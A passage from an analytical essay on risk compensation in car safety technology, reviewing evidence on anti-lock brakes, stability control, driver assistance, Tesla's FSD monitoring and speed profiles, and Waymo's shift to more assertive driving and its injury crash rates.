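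In a sample this large, even a 0.4 mph difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if nothing else differed. But the newest vehicles, which are more likely to have ABS, went about 1 mph faster than older ones. Once the researchers controlled for vehicle age, site and wet pavement, ABS made no significant difference to speed. They write that they found no significant differences among drivers going at least 66 to 69 mph, but one of their tables lists some. The tests in that table seem to leave out vehicle age, which could explain the discrepancy.

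The observers worked in daylight, mostly on straight roads and rarely in rain. They also measured only speed, so their result doesn't contradict the shorter gaps found in Oslo.

The second study followed fewer people much more closely. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent instrumented cars to 12 long-distance commuters for two months. For one of the months they disabled ABS by removing a fuse and hid every sign of it in the car. They told the drivers that the study was testing sensors. On the stretches of road they compared, average speed was 66.46 mph with ABS and 66.49 mph without it. Cornering, lane changes and overtaking didn't differ significantly either. The following-distance sensors failed in half the cars, but the remaining data suggested that drivers didn't compensate by following more closely with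 ABS, as gaps averaged about 1.5 seconds with it and 1.4 without.

Mazzae and colleagues thought their method was sensitive enough to detect compensation because it easily showed that younger people drove faster. But that difference was 3 to 5 mph, and a study with 12 drivers could find it and still miss an effect of 1 mph. The drivers also had little reason to compensate. Nobody had told them about the brakes, and ABS came on only 17 times in the study, usually because someone had braked over a bump, and only once in a situation that resembled an emergency.

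This suggests a way to reconcile the US results with the taxi studies. ABS is easy to overlook because it does nothing until the driver brakes hard or the road is slippery. In a national survey by NHTSA, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had it. In one of the agency's track experiments, a dummy car suddenly moved into the driver's path, and on dry pavement 69% of people didn't brake hard enough to trigger ABS or lock the wheels. A taxi driver who works through a Munich winter has far more chances to learn what the brakes can do, and earns more by getting to the next fare sooner. Hedlund's conditions, that people notice a safety measure and have a motive to take more risk because of it, probably hold for such drivers but not for many commuters. If so, the taxi studies may be right about taxi drivers but overstate how much most people change their driving.

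### Why cars ran off the road

If most drivers didn't become bolder, the extra run-off-road crashes may have happened because drivers misused the pedal. ABS makes a noise and shakes the pedal when it works, and some drivers may have taken their foot off in surprise. Others may have pumped the pedal, as people did with older brakes. In 1995 NHTSA, carmakers and insurers began teaching drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer", and the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes later shrank from 28% to 9%. Better hardware probably doesn't explain the improvement, since newer cars showed about the same increase as older ones in the later data.

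Broughton and Baughan's survey of about 21,000 British car owners also suggests that drivers' knowledge of ABS matters. After adjusting for mileage, age and other differences, they found that drivers with ABS reported 3% fewer accidents than drivers without it, a result that could easily be chance. Men up to 55 with ABS reported 16% fewer accidents, while women with ABS reported 18% more, though the increase for women was not quite statistically significant. Among drivers with ABS, those who knew more about it reported fewer accidents. If risk compensation were the main problem, one might expect them to report more, because the people who understand the brakes best are best placed to exploit them. However, careful drivers may also be more likely to learn about ABS, and only 26% of the owners returned a usable questionnaire.

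Pedal misuse can't be the full explanation. Drivers who let go of the brake should also hit the car ahead more often, but even in the early years ABS reduced fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads by 24%.

Steering fits the pattern better. Without ABS, a driver who brakes hard and turns the wheel sharply keeps sliding straight ahead, perhaps into the car in front. With ABS, the car turns and misses the obstacle but may leave the road. Kahane and Dang add that on a wet road, hard braking uses up most of the tires' grip, so even moderate steering can start a spin. This would explain why collisions with other vehicles fell while crashes into trees and poles rose, and why both changes were larger on slippery roads. It would also explain why the largest increase was in cars that hit something sideways. The direct evidence is weaker, because drivers in NHTSA's simulator and track experiments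 did steer too sharply, but few of them left the road.

Harless and Hoffer proposed in 2002 that drinking drivers caused the problem. They found that from 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with ABS had 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while other drivers had 11% fewer. Kahane and Dang repeated the comparison on data from 1995 to 2007 and at first got a similar result, with run-off-road crashes up 54% among drinkers and down 1% among everyone else. But the 54% depended on a small comparison group of drinkers, with 272 crashes in cars without ABS and 205 in cars with it. Taken literally, these numbers would mean that people drink much less when their car has ABS. When Kahane and Dang used one comparison group for everybody, the increases were 9% for drinkers and 2% for others. On wet, snowy and icy roads, they were 26% and 23%. Alcohol therefore explains little of the later increase, though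 Harless and Hoffer could still be right about the early years.

Kahane and Dang found none of the explanations convincing. Learning explains the decline from 28% to 9% well, and steering explains the kinds of crash that remain. Neither explanation involves risk compensation, because in both cases drivers can be exactly as cautious as before. Much of the shortfall in f may therefore not come from drivers accepting more risk. But compensation remains possible on wet bends, where a faster driver would also be more likely to run off the road, and NHTSA observed little driving of that kind in its studies.

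### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) adds to ABS the ability to counter a spin. Sensors compare the direction the driver is steering with the car's actual movement. When the two differ, ESC brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power to bring the car back into line. ABS acts only when the driver brakes, but ESC acts automatically, often without the driver noticing.

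Electronic stability control (ESC) has much larger benefits. *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) compared models from just before and just after they gained ESC. Fatal rollovers fell by 60% in cars and 74% in light trucks. Other fatal single-vehicle crashes, excluding those with pedestrians or cyclists, fell by 31% in cars and 46% in light trucks. Kahane and Dang had estimated from earlier data that cars with both ABS and ESC have 30% fewer fatal run-off-road crashes than cars with neither, compared with a 9% increase from ABS alone.

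This is what one would expect if people compensate only for safety measures they notice. Deaths outside the car are a further check, as with seatbelts. Kahane found that fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 6% for cars and rose by 11% for light trucks, but neither change was statistically significant.

The contrast with ABS can't prove that ESC kept its safety gain because drivers don't notice it. Kahane measured what happened after ESC arrived, and we can't calculate f without a separate estimate of its engineering effect. Fatal rollovers in cars might have fallen by 70% if nobody had changed their driving. ESC also differs from ABS in more than visibility. A driver can pump anti-lock brakes or steer off the road while using them, whereas ESC corrects the driver's mistakes automatically. ESC could therefore outperform ABS even if nobody compensated for either system.

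A better test would keep the device the same and change only how well drivers know it. Smiley and Rochford came close to this in a 1991 experiment for Transport Canada, described in Mazzae and colleagues' roadside study. On a closed course, 40 people drove with ABS after hearing about its benefits, and half of them first practiced emergency stops for 30 minutes. Those who had practiced drove faster than people with ordinary brakes, while those who had only heard the explanation were not significantly faster. The drivers with ABS also pressed the brake pedal harder. Smiley and Rochford linked the changes in behavior more to knowing that the car had ABS than to practice with it, but the speed results seem to suggest the opposite. With 20 people in each group and little real danger on the track, the experiment can't show whether knowledge or practice matters more.

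## Driver assistance, attention and speed

Driver assistance includes systems that act only in an emergency and systems that do much of the driving for the whole trip. The main example of the first kind is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which monitors the road ahead and brakes when the car is about to hit something and the driver hasn't reacted. Like electronic stability control, AEB rarely intervenes, so drivers seldom see it work.

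The second kind is partial automation, which combines two features. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver sets and slows for vehicles ahead, while lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Tesla's Autopilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Ford's BlueCruise all do both, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

Hedlund's conditions suggest that people will compensate much more for partial automation than for AEB. A driver who switches on Autopilot notices it at once, has less to do, and has a motive and the freedom to take advantage of that. The driver can go faster with the press of a button, or pay less attention to the road and more to a phone, a meal or the scenery.

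### Speed

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has measured how these systems affect speed. In *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022) gave 40 drivers from the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 or a 2016 Range Rover Evoque for about four weeks. In free-flowing traffic, where drivers can choose their own speed, the probability of speeding was 77% when people controlled the car by hand, 95% with adaptive cruise control, and 96% with both adaptive cruise control and lane centering.

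The speeders also went slightly faster with driver assistance. Monfort and colleagues found that they exceeded the limit by an average of 6.1 mph when driving by hand, 7.0 mph with adaptive cruise control and 7.1 mph with lane centering added, so lane centering made almost no further difference to speed. The differences were largest on highways with a 55 mph limit, where drivers set adaptive cruise control about 8 mph over the limit on average, according to CBT News' *Drivers speeding more with ADAS tech, IIHS study finds*.

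Insurance Journal's *Insurance Safety Institute Finds Adaptive Cruise Control Raises Fatal Crash Risk* (2021) attributes the speeding to drivers' feeling that the system makes driving safer. That would be risk compensation, but speed data don't show why drivers sped. They may also switch on cruise control when the road is clear and they already want to go fast. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) points out that drivers choose a speed to "set and forget", so a small excess they might have corrected by hand can last for many miles.

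IIHS estimated that the faster cruising speeds raised the risk of a fatal crash by 10%. This must be calculated from the speeds, since 40 people driving for four weeks would have too few fatal crashes to count. The estimate also leaves out any crashes that adaptive cruise control may prevent by keeping a safe distance. Suppose the system would cut fatal crashes by 20% if nobody changed speed. The extra speed would then reduce the benefit to 12% (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88), so f would be −0.4. If the system would cut them by only 5%, fatal crashes would rise by 4.5% with the extra speed, and f would be −1.9. Whether the extra speed reduces the benefit or outweighs it therefore depends on the size of the engineering effect, which the study didn't measure.

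Speeding can also reduce the protection that collision avoidance systems provide. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), attributes two crashes partly to drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. In one, in Philadelphia in March 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise was traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit a stopped car, and two people died. Braking to a stop from 72 mph takes about 2.6 times the distance needed from 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph, the Ford's collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

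The driver was also impaired and probably using her phone, and she might have driven just as fast without BlueCruise. But the car had a system that could help keep it to the speed limit, and Ford didn't require it to be on during partial automation. Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that the NTSB has since asked Ford to reduce "excessive speeding" as well as inattention.

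### Attention

Drivers' attention fell far more than their speed changed. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, people were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. Once they were used to lane centering, driving with neither hand on the wheel was over 12 times as likely as in manual driving.

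IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab then ran two more month-long studies, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). In the first, 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The researchers compared how often the drivers ate, groomed themselves or used electronics while driving on highways with and without Pilot Assist.

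Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The first drove before either update, the second after an improvement to lane centering, and the third after a further change to the attention reminders. All three groups did more of these distracting activities with Pilot Assist on. The first two groups were distracted more often under Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time from the beginning and stayed near that level.

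The researchers had changed their recruitment and enrolled only frequent highway drivers in the third group, and they said they couldn't link the differences between groups to the updates. The results therefore don't show that the new reminders failed or made things worse. The comparison between driving with and without Pilot Assist can also mislead, even though it involves the same people. If a driver turns the system on because she wants to answer a message, the system will appear to have caused a distraction she had already planned. She might have sent the message even without help steering.

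In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only through a steering wheel sensor. If it didn't detect the driver's hands, it showed a reminder, then issued louder and more insistent warnings, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

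The drivers covered a little more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings, or roughly one every three miles. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of these ended in a lockout, 12 of them involving the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. The video showed that drivers had learned how the reminders worked. Around the time of each alert, they spent more time looking away from the road, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel, and they let go of the wheel again sooner after the alert stopped. A company that tracked only escalations might wrongly report that its drivers had become much more attentive.

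Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards are needed to get them to pay attention to the road. It is unclear how much danger the change in behavior added. Each lapse was shorter, which should help, but lapses also became more frequent, and if they become frequent enough, the brief periods of attention between them do little good.

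These are small samples of volunteers in borrowed cars. Maheshri and Winston also warn that people may drive differently when they know they are being watched, and that people who agree to constant monitoring may be unusual. Both problems probably make the drivers look more careful than average, so neither is a good reason to dismiss the rise in distraction.

### Chosen and unchosen inattention

A driver who picks up a phone because the car is steering has accepted some risk in exchange for something else. But passive watching also makes people less attentive when they are trying to concentrate. When almost nothing happens for half an hour, their minds wander and they become slower to notice an important event. This isn't risk compensation, because they haven't decided to take more risk, and telling them to be careful may do little to fix it.

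Most of the distractions IIHS recorded, such as eating and grooming, were at least partly deliberate, though drivers may have turned to them out of boredom. The rise over several weeks is more informative, because fatigue from passive watching should build up during a trip and mostly disappear by the next morning, whereas trust in the system, or knowledge of what it allows, can grow over a month. The first two Volvo groups and the Tesla drivers fit the explanation based on trust or knowledge. The third Volvo group doesn't favor either explanation, because its distraction was high from the start.

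The best evidence that the Tesla drivers chose to divert their attention is how they responded to reminders. They reacted quickly when a warning was about to escalate, and as the weeks passed they returned to other activities sooner. Drivers whose minds had drifted without their noticing could not have adjusted so precisely to the system's rules.

However, these studies are much better at detecting chosen inattention than unchosen inattention. A camera can record a phone in a driver's hand, but a driver who stares at the road while thinking about work looks attentive. The findings show that drivers choose some of their inattention, but not what share of it.

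The other BlueCruise crash the NTSB investigated shows how hard it is to tell deliberate reliance from unintended distraction in a single case. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford traveling at about 75 mph hit a stationary car at night and killed the other driver, who was drunk. The Ford had warned its driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. The second warning came almost 900 feet before the stopped car, which another driver had just swerved around. The Ford driver later told the company he was "definitely paying attention", though he might have glanced at the navigation screen. The NTSB blamed distraction and overreliance. He may have decided that BlueCruise could handle the road while he looked at the screen, or he may not have realized how long he was looking away.

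Experiments could better separate chosen distraction from causes drivers don't choose, such as fatigue. Researchers could ask some drivers to put their phones out of reach, then measure how quickly they notice a hazard with and without partial automation. If these drivers were still slower with automation, most of that slowing would not come from chosen distraction. Researchers could also pay some drivers to stay attentive, since a reward should reduce chosen distraction more than fatigue.

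### Crashes with emergency systems

The largest recent study of these systems' effects comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which combines data from carmakers and the US government. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched the equipment of 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states. For each feature, it compared crashes the feature might prevent with crashes it should hardly affect, much as Kahane and Dang did for anti-lock brakes.

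The table gives the estimated change for vehicles with each feature. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

| Equipment and type of crash | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB, hitting the vehicle ahead | −49%* | −55%* | −42%* |
| Pedestrian AEB, hitting pedestrians or cyclists | −9%* (injury crashes only) | −8%* | −10%* |
| Lane departure warning alone, leaving the road | −2% | −5% | Not significant |
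| Warning plus lane keeping, leaving the road | −5%* | −9%* | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering, leaving the road | −4%* | −11%* | −12%* |

AEB roughly halves the number of times a car runs into the vehicle ahead. This estimate comes from cars on real roads, so it already includes some of the drivers' response. If people with AEB followed more closely and hit more cars, the estimated benefit would be smaller. The comparison would miss bolder driving that increased both sets of crashes equally, which is one reason Maheshri and Winston distrust studies that include only vehicles that crashed. PARTS also knew only which features a car had when it left the factory, not whether they were on.

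AEB's results for pedestrians are much worse than a forecast would suggest. Maheshri and Winston cite a 2019 simulation by Haus, Sherony and Gabler, in which AEB reduced pedestrians' risk of death by up to 85%. If that were the engineering effect, a real reduction of 10% in fatal and serious crashes would put f at about −0.88. But 85% is the simulation's upper estimate, and real systems may perform much worse for reasons unrelated to drivers. US rules that take effect in 2029 will require AEB to detect pedestrians at night. When Maheshri, Winston and Wu discussed the rules in *AI at the Wheel* (2026), no system on the market met all the new requirements.

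Maheshri, Winston and Wu avoid the problem with crash records by studying every car registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018, including those that never crashed. Carmakers often put driver assistance on the expensive version of a model several years before the cheaper ones. For example, the top version of the Acura MDX got it in model year 2015 and the middle version in 2018, while the basic version still didn't have it in 2018. This let the researchers check whether accidents fell when a version gained the technology, compared with other versions of the same car.

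Maheshri and colleagues found that driver assistance cut single-vehicle accidents by 14% and multivehicle accidents by 11%. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. The estimated change in fatal multivehicle accidents was close to zero, with a margin of error from a 22% fall to a 28% rise. The systems were mainly emergency braking, warnings and adaptive cruise control, so these results are weak evidence about cars that also steer.

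The study counts what happened on ordinary roads, so its estimates already include the effects of any risk compensation and any extra crashes from people driving more. Cars with driver assistance covered about 4% more miles, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers considered whether safer drivers had bought the better-equipped versions, and found only small differences in buyers' age, income and household size.

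The gap between the 11% reduction in Texas and PARTS's 49% could exist even if drivers offset none of AEB's benefit, because AEB can only prevent a car from hitting something in front of it. If such crashes made up a fifth of a car's collisions with other vehicles, halving them would reduce the total by about 10%, close to the Texas figure. The one-fifth share is only an assumption, and the Texas cars had other features too.

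I would put more weight on the direction of the Texas effect than on its exact size, including the estimated one-third reduction in fatal crashes. Maheshri and colleagues estimated in an earlier draft that driver assistance cut all accidents by more than 50% and fatal ones by nearly two-thirds. The published estimates are much lower and much more plausible, but such a large revision suggests that the method is sensitive to how researchers process the data.

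### Crashes with partial automation

Nobody has found a comparable benefit from partial automation. In the PARTS data, cars with lane centering left the road 4% less often than cars with no lane features, while cars with only warnings and lane keeping left it 5% less often. Lane centering may help more in the worst crashes, where the reduction was 12%, but the margin of error runs from 1% to 21%.

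Insurance claims follow a similar pattern. Work Truck, a trade magazine, describes an analysis of Nissan and BMW vehicles by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate. BMWs and Minis with adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer property damage claims, but adding partial automation brought no further significant reduction for them or for the Nissans. The records don't show whether the system was switched on or what kind of road the car was on, so a large number of minor collisions in town could hide a benefit on highways.

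*Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer* (Funk, 2026) reports the NTSB's view that hands-free systems are convenient but don't improve safety, because people rely on them too much and end up looking at their phones and screens. This explanation is plausible, but the crash data don't establish it. Partial automation might prevent almost no crashes even with an attentive driver, in which case the engineering effect is about zero and f has no meaning. Or it might prevent many, and distraction might cancel out the whole gain, in which case f is −1. Telling these cases apart would require crash rates for attentive drivers with the system on and off, on the same roads.

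### Tesla's attention monitoring

Attention monitoring guards against this kind of offset, but drivers dislike it because it interrupts them. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) describes a Twitter exchange about Full Self-Driving (FSD), which can obey traffic signals and change lanes but still needs an attentive driver. A user suggested that people with more than 10,000 miles on FSD shouldn't get reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed and said an update was coming. NHTSA began looking into it.

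In several of the IIHS groups, drivers became less attentive as they gained experience. Although experienced drivers may know better where the system struggles, the proposal to remove reminders for the most experienced owners could therefore affect the people who have come to trust the system most.

Under regulatory pressure, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in December 2023, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to better ensure that drivers pay attention when using Autopilot. The IIHS study of Tesla drivers used a 2020 car with the older monitoring, so we can't use it to judge how well the recall worked.

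Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that many owners now say they can take their hands off the wheel for extended periods, although Tesla's stated rule is that drivers must be "fully attentive" with their hands on the wheel. This is a large change from a reminder every three miles. Tesla may still require as much attention as before, because the car now tracks the driver's eyes and head as well as steering, and checking hands matters less when a camera can track where the driver is looking. But owners now avoid much of the interruption they complained about, and whether they watch the road depends mainly on how well the camera works.

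There is reason to doubt that it works well enough. NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep or otherwise not paying attention in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while FSD is running. "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away," he said (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). His account closely matches risk compensation, because he connects his behavior to the system's improvement. The videos don't show how common sleeping is, or whether a driver planned to nap or nodded off while trying to watch the road.

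In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, asked the US transportation secretary what regulators would do about sleeping drivers. He also objected to a Tesla message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. The message may be good advice for a tired person already on the highway if FSD drives better than they would. But people who expect this help may be more willing to set out tired, and Tesla would need to count those extra trips to know whether the message reduces harm.

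European regulators require drivers to pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can turn on FSD. The Dutch vehicle authority approved the system in April 2026, after 18 months of assessment and 1.6 million kilometers of driving in Europe, and by September five more EU countries had accepted that approval. A quiz can correct a mistaken belief about what the car can do, but an owner who sleeps at the wheel may already understand the rules.

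The available evidence can't show how much of the gain from the 2023 recall is left. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified three more fatal US crashes in federal filings, but regulators had redacted parts of the records. The crash count also needs to be compared with the miles driven with the system on and with how attentive drivers were before and after the recall. The Dutch safety assessment might help with some of this, but it has been confidential since 2024 at Tesla's request.

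## How aggressively Tesla and Waymo cars are set to drive

A driver using adaptive cruise control can give up part of its benefit by setting a higher speed. When software also steers, changes lanes and decides when to pull out, settings determine much more of the safety margin. Someone has to choose how far over the speed limit the car may go to keep up with traffic, how large a gap it needs before it merges, and whether it goes first when it reaches a four-way stop at the same time as another car. If better software makes it safer to merge into a given gap, someone can use the improvement to merge into smaller gaps instead. Tesla lets each driver make some of these choices, while Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, makes them for its whole fleet.

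### Tesla's speed profiles

Drivers using FSD, Tesla's supervised self-driving system, can choose among several speed profiles. When Tesla released the Mad Max profile in October 2025, the others were, from slowest to fastest, Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry. In faster profiles, the car also changes lanes more often. David Shepardson of Reuters reported that Mad Max is the fastest profile and that some drivers said it could exceed posted speed limits. Tesla didn't respond to Reuters, but it shared a post that described the car weaving through traffic and recommended the mode to anyone "running late".

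Tesla had first tried Mad Max seven years earlier, in a 2018 beta, but withdrew it after a public outcry, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*. In 2019 Elon Musk told investors that the more aggressive modes would carry "a slight chance of a fender bender" when merging, though not of a serious accident, and that drivers would have to accept this to get anywhere on Los Angeles freeways. Jalopnik's writer partly agreed, because other drivers keep cutting in front of anyone who drives timidly in heavy traffic. But Musk was describing slow merging in dense traffic, and owners have since reported FSD going at least 15 mph over the limit. A car needs about 50% more distance to brake from 80 mph than from 65.

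Tesla has had to remove an aggressive setting before. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, it recalled about 54,000 cars to disable an FSD feature that let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if they detected nobody nearby. Many people drive this way, but regulators were unwilling to let a company program a fleet to do it.

Like partial automation in general, Mad Max meets all of Hedlund's conditions. Whether choosing it is risk compensation depends on how the driver would have driven otherwise. A driver who trusts FSD more after an update and moves from Standard to Mad Max is trading safety for speed, but one who has always driven at 80 mph and now lets the car do it may not be taking any more risk than before.

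### What the federal investigation covers

NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD on October 7, 2025. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the investigation covers about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA contacted Tesla about the new Mad Max mode later that month. Jalopnik's headline says that Mad Max triggered an investigation, but NHTSA had already opened this one.

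Most of the reports describe cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In six, a car using FSD entered an intersection against a red light and crashed, and four of these crashes injured people. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since made changes. Some of the cars had stopped completely at the red light before driving on. This looks more like software misreading a signal than being set to drive fast, so the 58 reports are poor evidence of how dangerous a fast profile is.

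But NHTSA's main concern is whether drivers get enough warning to step in when FSD does something unexpected, and that concern does apply to fast profiles. A car that drives faster and changes lanes more often gives its driver less time to react and more maneuvers to supervise, even if the software makes no more mistakes per maneuver.

There appear to be no public figures on how many owners choose each profile or how often cars crash in each. NHTSA's requests to Tesla may not provide them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent that December, asks for monthly mileage with FSD on and off, but not for a breakdown by profile. It also asks for more than 30 details about each incident, including the software version and the car's speed when the first alert sounded, but not the profile in use.

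Even with those figures, comparing profiles would be difficult. If cars in Mad Max crashed twice as often per mile as cars in Chill, it could be because impatient people choose Mad Max, or because people use it on busier roads. Tesla could get a much better answer by randomly assigning the default profile when owners first install an update. Many people keep the default, so a difference in crashes between the groups would show the effect of the profile itself.

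The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek counted it as one of three federal investigations into FSD. Tesla's overall safety figures are also in dispute. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in a letter telling NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with "misleading and incomplete safety statistics".

Tesla now runs robotaxis too, and the company decides how fast those cars go. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition alleging that they speed in school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles, rests on three videos and reports no crashes. NHTSA began evaluating it in October and hasn't yet decided whether to investigate.

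### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

For years Waymo's cars were famous in San Francisco for driving politely. If one reached a four-way stop at the same time as another car, it would wait. This changed in 2025. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes two Waymos changing lanes together in a tunnel. Another left a four-way stop at the same time as the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signaling. In San Bruno, police stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. One man noticed that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front.

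Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking a lane. The law forbids crossing a double yellow line, but it also forbids obstructing traffic, and most people would go around the truck, as Waymo's cars now do.

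Waymo says it never set out to make its cars break rules and that it designed them to stop fully at stop signs, according to an interview with Bindley in Alabama Public Radio's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* However, one resident told Bindley that a friend had seen a Waymo roll through a stop sign.

Customers benefit from the change. One frequent rider used to avoid Waymo for trips downtown, after a car got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle. She now thinks the cars maneuver as well as an Uber driver, perhaps better, though they sometimes pass other cars more closely than she expects. Waymo competes with human drivers, which may partly explain the change. But Ludwick's stated reason was traffic, and a car that blocks a street also causes problems for people who don't use Waymo.

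More serious violations involved school buses. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off, and Austin's school district counted at least 19 cases that autumn in which Waymos illegally passed its buses. Waymo recalled its software in December. The violations came at about the same time as the more assertive driving, which may have caused them, but the software may instead have misread the buses' lights and stop signs.

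### When other people exploit a cautious car

Waymo's argument is partly about other people's behavior. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball modeled a pedestrian and a car meeting at a crossing as a version of the game of chicken. Each can go or wait. Both would rather go first, but if both go, the pedestrian gets hurt. The pedestrian can't be sure that a human driver is paying attention, which is a reason to wait.

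Suppose crossing first would save a pedestrian 10 seconds, and avoiding a collision is worth 100 million seconds to them, or about three years. They should cross first only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 10 million. Few people would trust an unknown driver that much. But if everyone knows that a driverless car always stops, the pedestrian's best choice is to cross first every time, and on a busy street the car may wait a long time. Millard-Ball expected this to slow driverless cars in cities, and perhaps to make cities better for walking.

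The pedestrian's response is a form of risk compensation by people outside the car. A more cautious car makes crossing safer, and people use the added safety to cross more boldly. If the car stops every time, they save time and lose nothing. They can still get hurt if they step out too late for any car to stop, or if they get into the habit and do the same in front of human drivers. Drivers behind are also at risk, because they may rear-end a robotaxi that keeps stopping, or swerve to get past it.

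Some kinds of assertiveness could reduce risk. At a four-way stop, a car can edge forward to signal that it is about to take its turn and still brake if the other driver goes. This gives up almost none of the car's safety margin and ends a standoff that might otherwise lead both cars to move at once. Driving faster toward a crosswalk might also discourage people from stepping out, but the car would need more distance to stop for anyone who did.

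There is little field evidence that people exploit cautious self-driving cars. Bindley reports that drivers could count on a Waymo to let them in, but nobody seems to have measured how often people took advantage of this or whether crashes followed. In the 2016 experiment *Ghost Driver*, Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat, so that the car appeared to be driving itself, and observed 67 people who encountered it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The encounters went smoothly except when the car moved into the crosswalk just as someone was about to cross. The study therefore shows the problems caused by badly timed assertiveness more clearly than any caused by caution. But it couldn't test exploitation well, because people need repeated encounters to learn that a car will always give way.

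### Injury crashes before and after

If the more assertive driving were much more dangerous, Waymo's injury rate should have risen. By Waymo's count, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million driverless miles through June 2026, whoever was at fault. The estimate for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower. The human estimate includes drunk and distracted drivers and is adjusted upward for crashes not reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurers' institute IIHS, also found a lower crash rate than for human drivers, using data from about 50 million driverless miles.

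Each of Waymo's releases covers all its driving to date, so older miles, when the cars drove more politely, are mixed with newer ones. Waymo's cumulative rate was 0.74 in a release covering 127 million miles, which CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) dates to the end of September 2025. The rate was 0.71 in Waymo's figures for both December and March 2026. Subtracting the September totals from the June totals gives the figures for the last nine months. The crash counts below are Waymo's published rates multiplied by its mileage.

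| Area | Injury crashes and miles through September 2025 | Rate per million miles | Injury crashes and miles, October 2025 to June 2026 | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 33 in 56.5 million | 0.58 | 19 in 35.6 million | 0.53 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 34 in 38.8 million | 0.88 | 21 in 43.6 million | 0.48 |
| Los Angeles | 23 in 25.5 million | 0.90 | 35 in 41.6 million | 0.84 |
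| Austin | 4 in 6.3 million | 0.63 | 7 in 14.7 million | 0.48 |
| Atlanta (added in 2026, includes some earlier miles) | – | – | 7 in 8.6 million | 0.81 |
| All | 94 in 127.2 million | 0.74 | 89 in 144.2 million | 0.62 |

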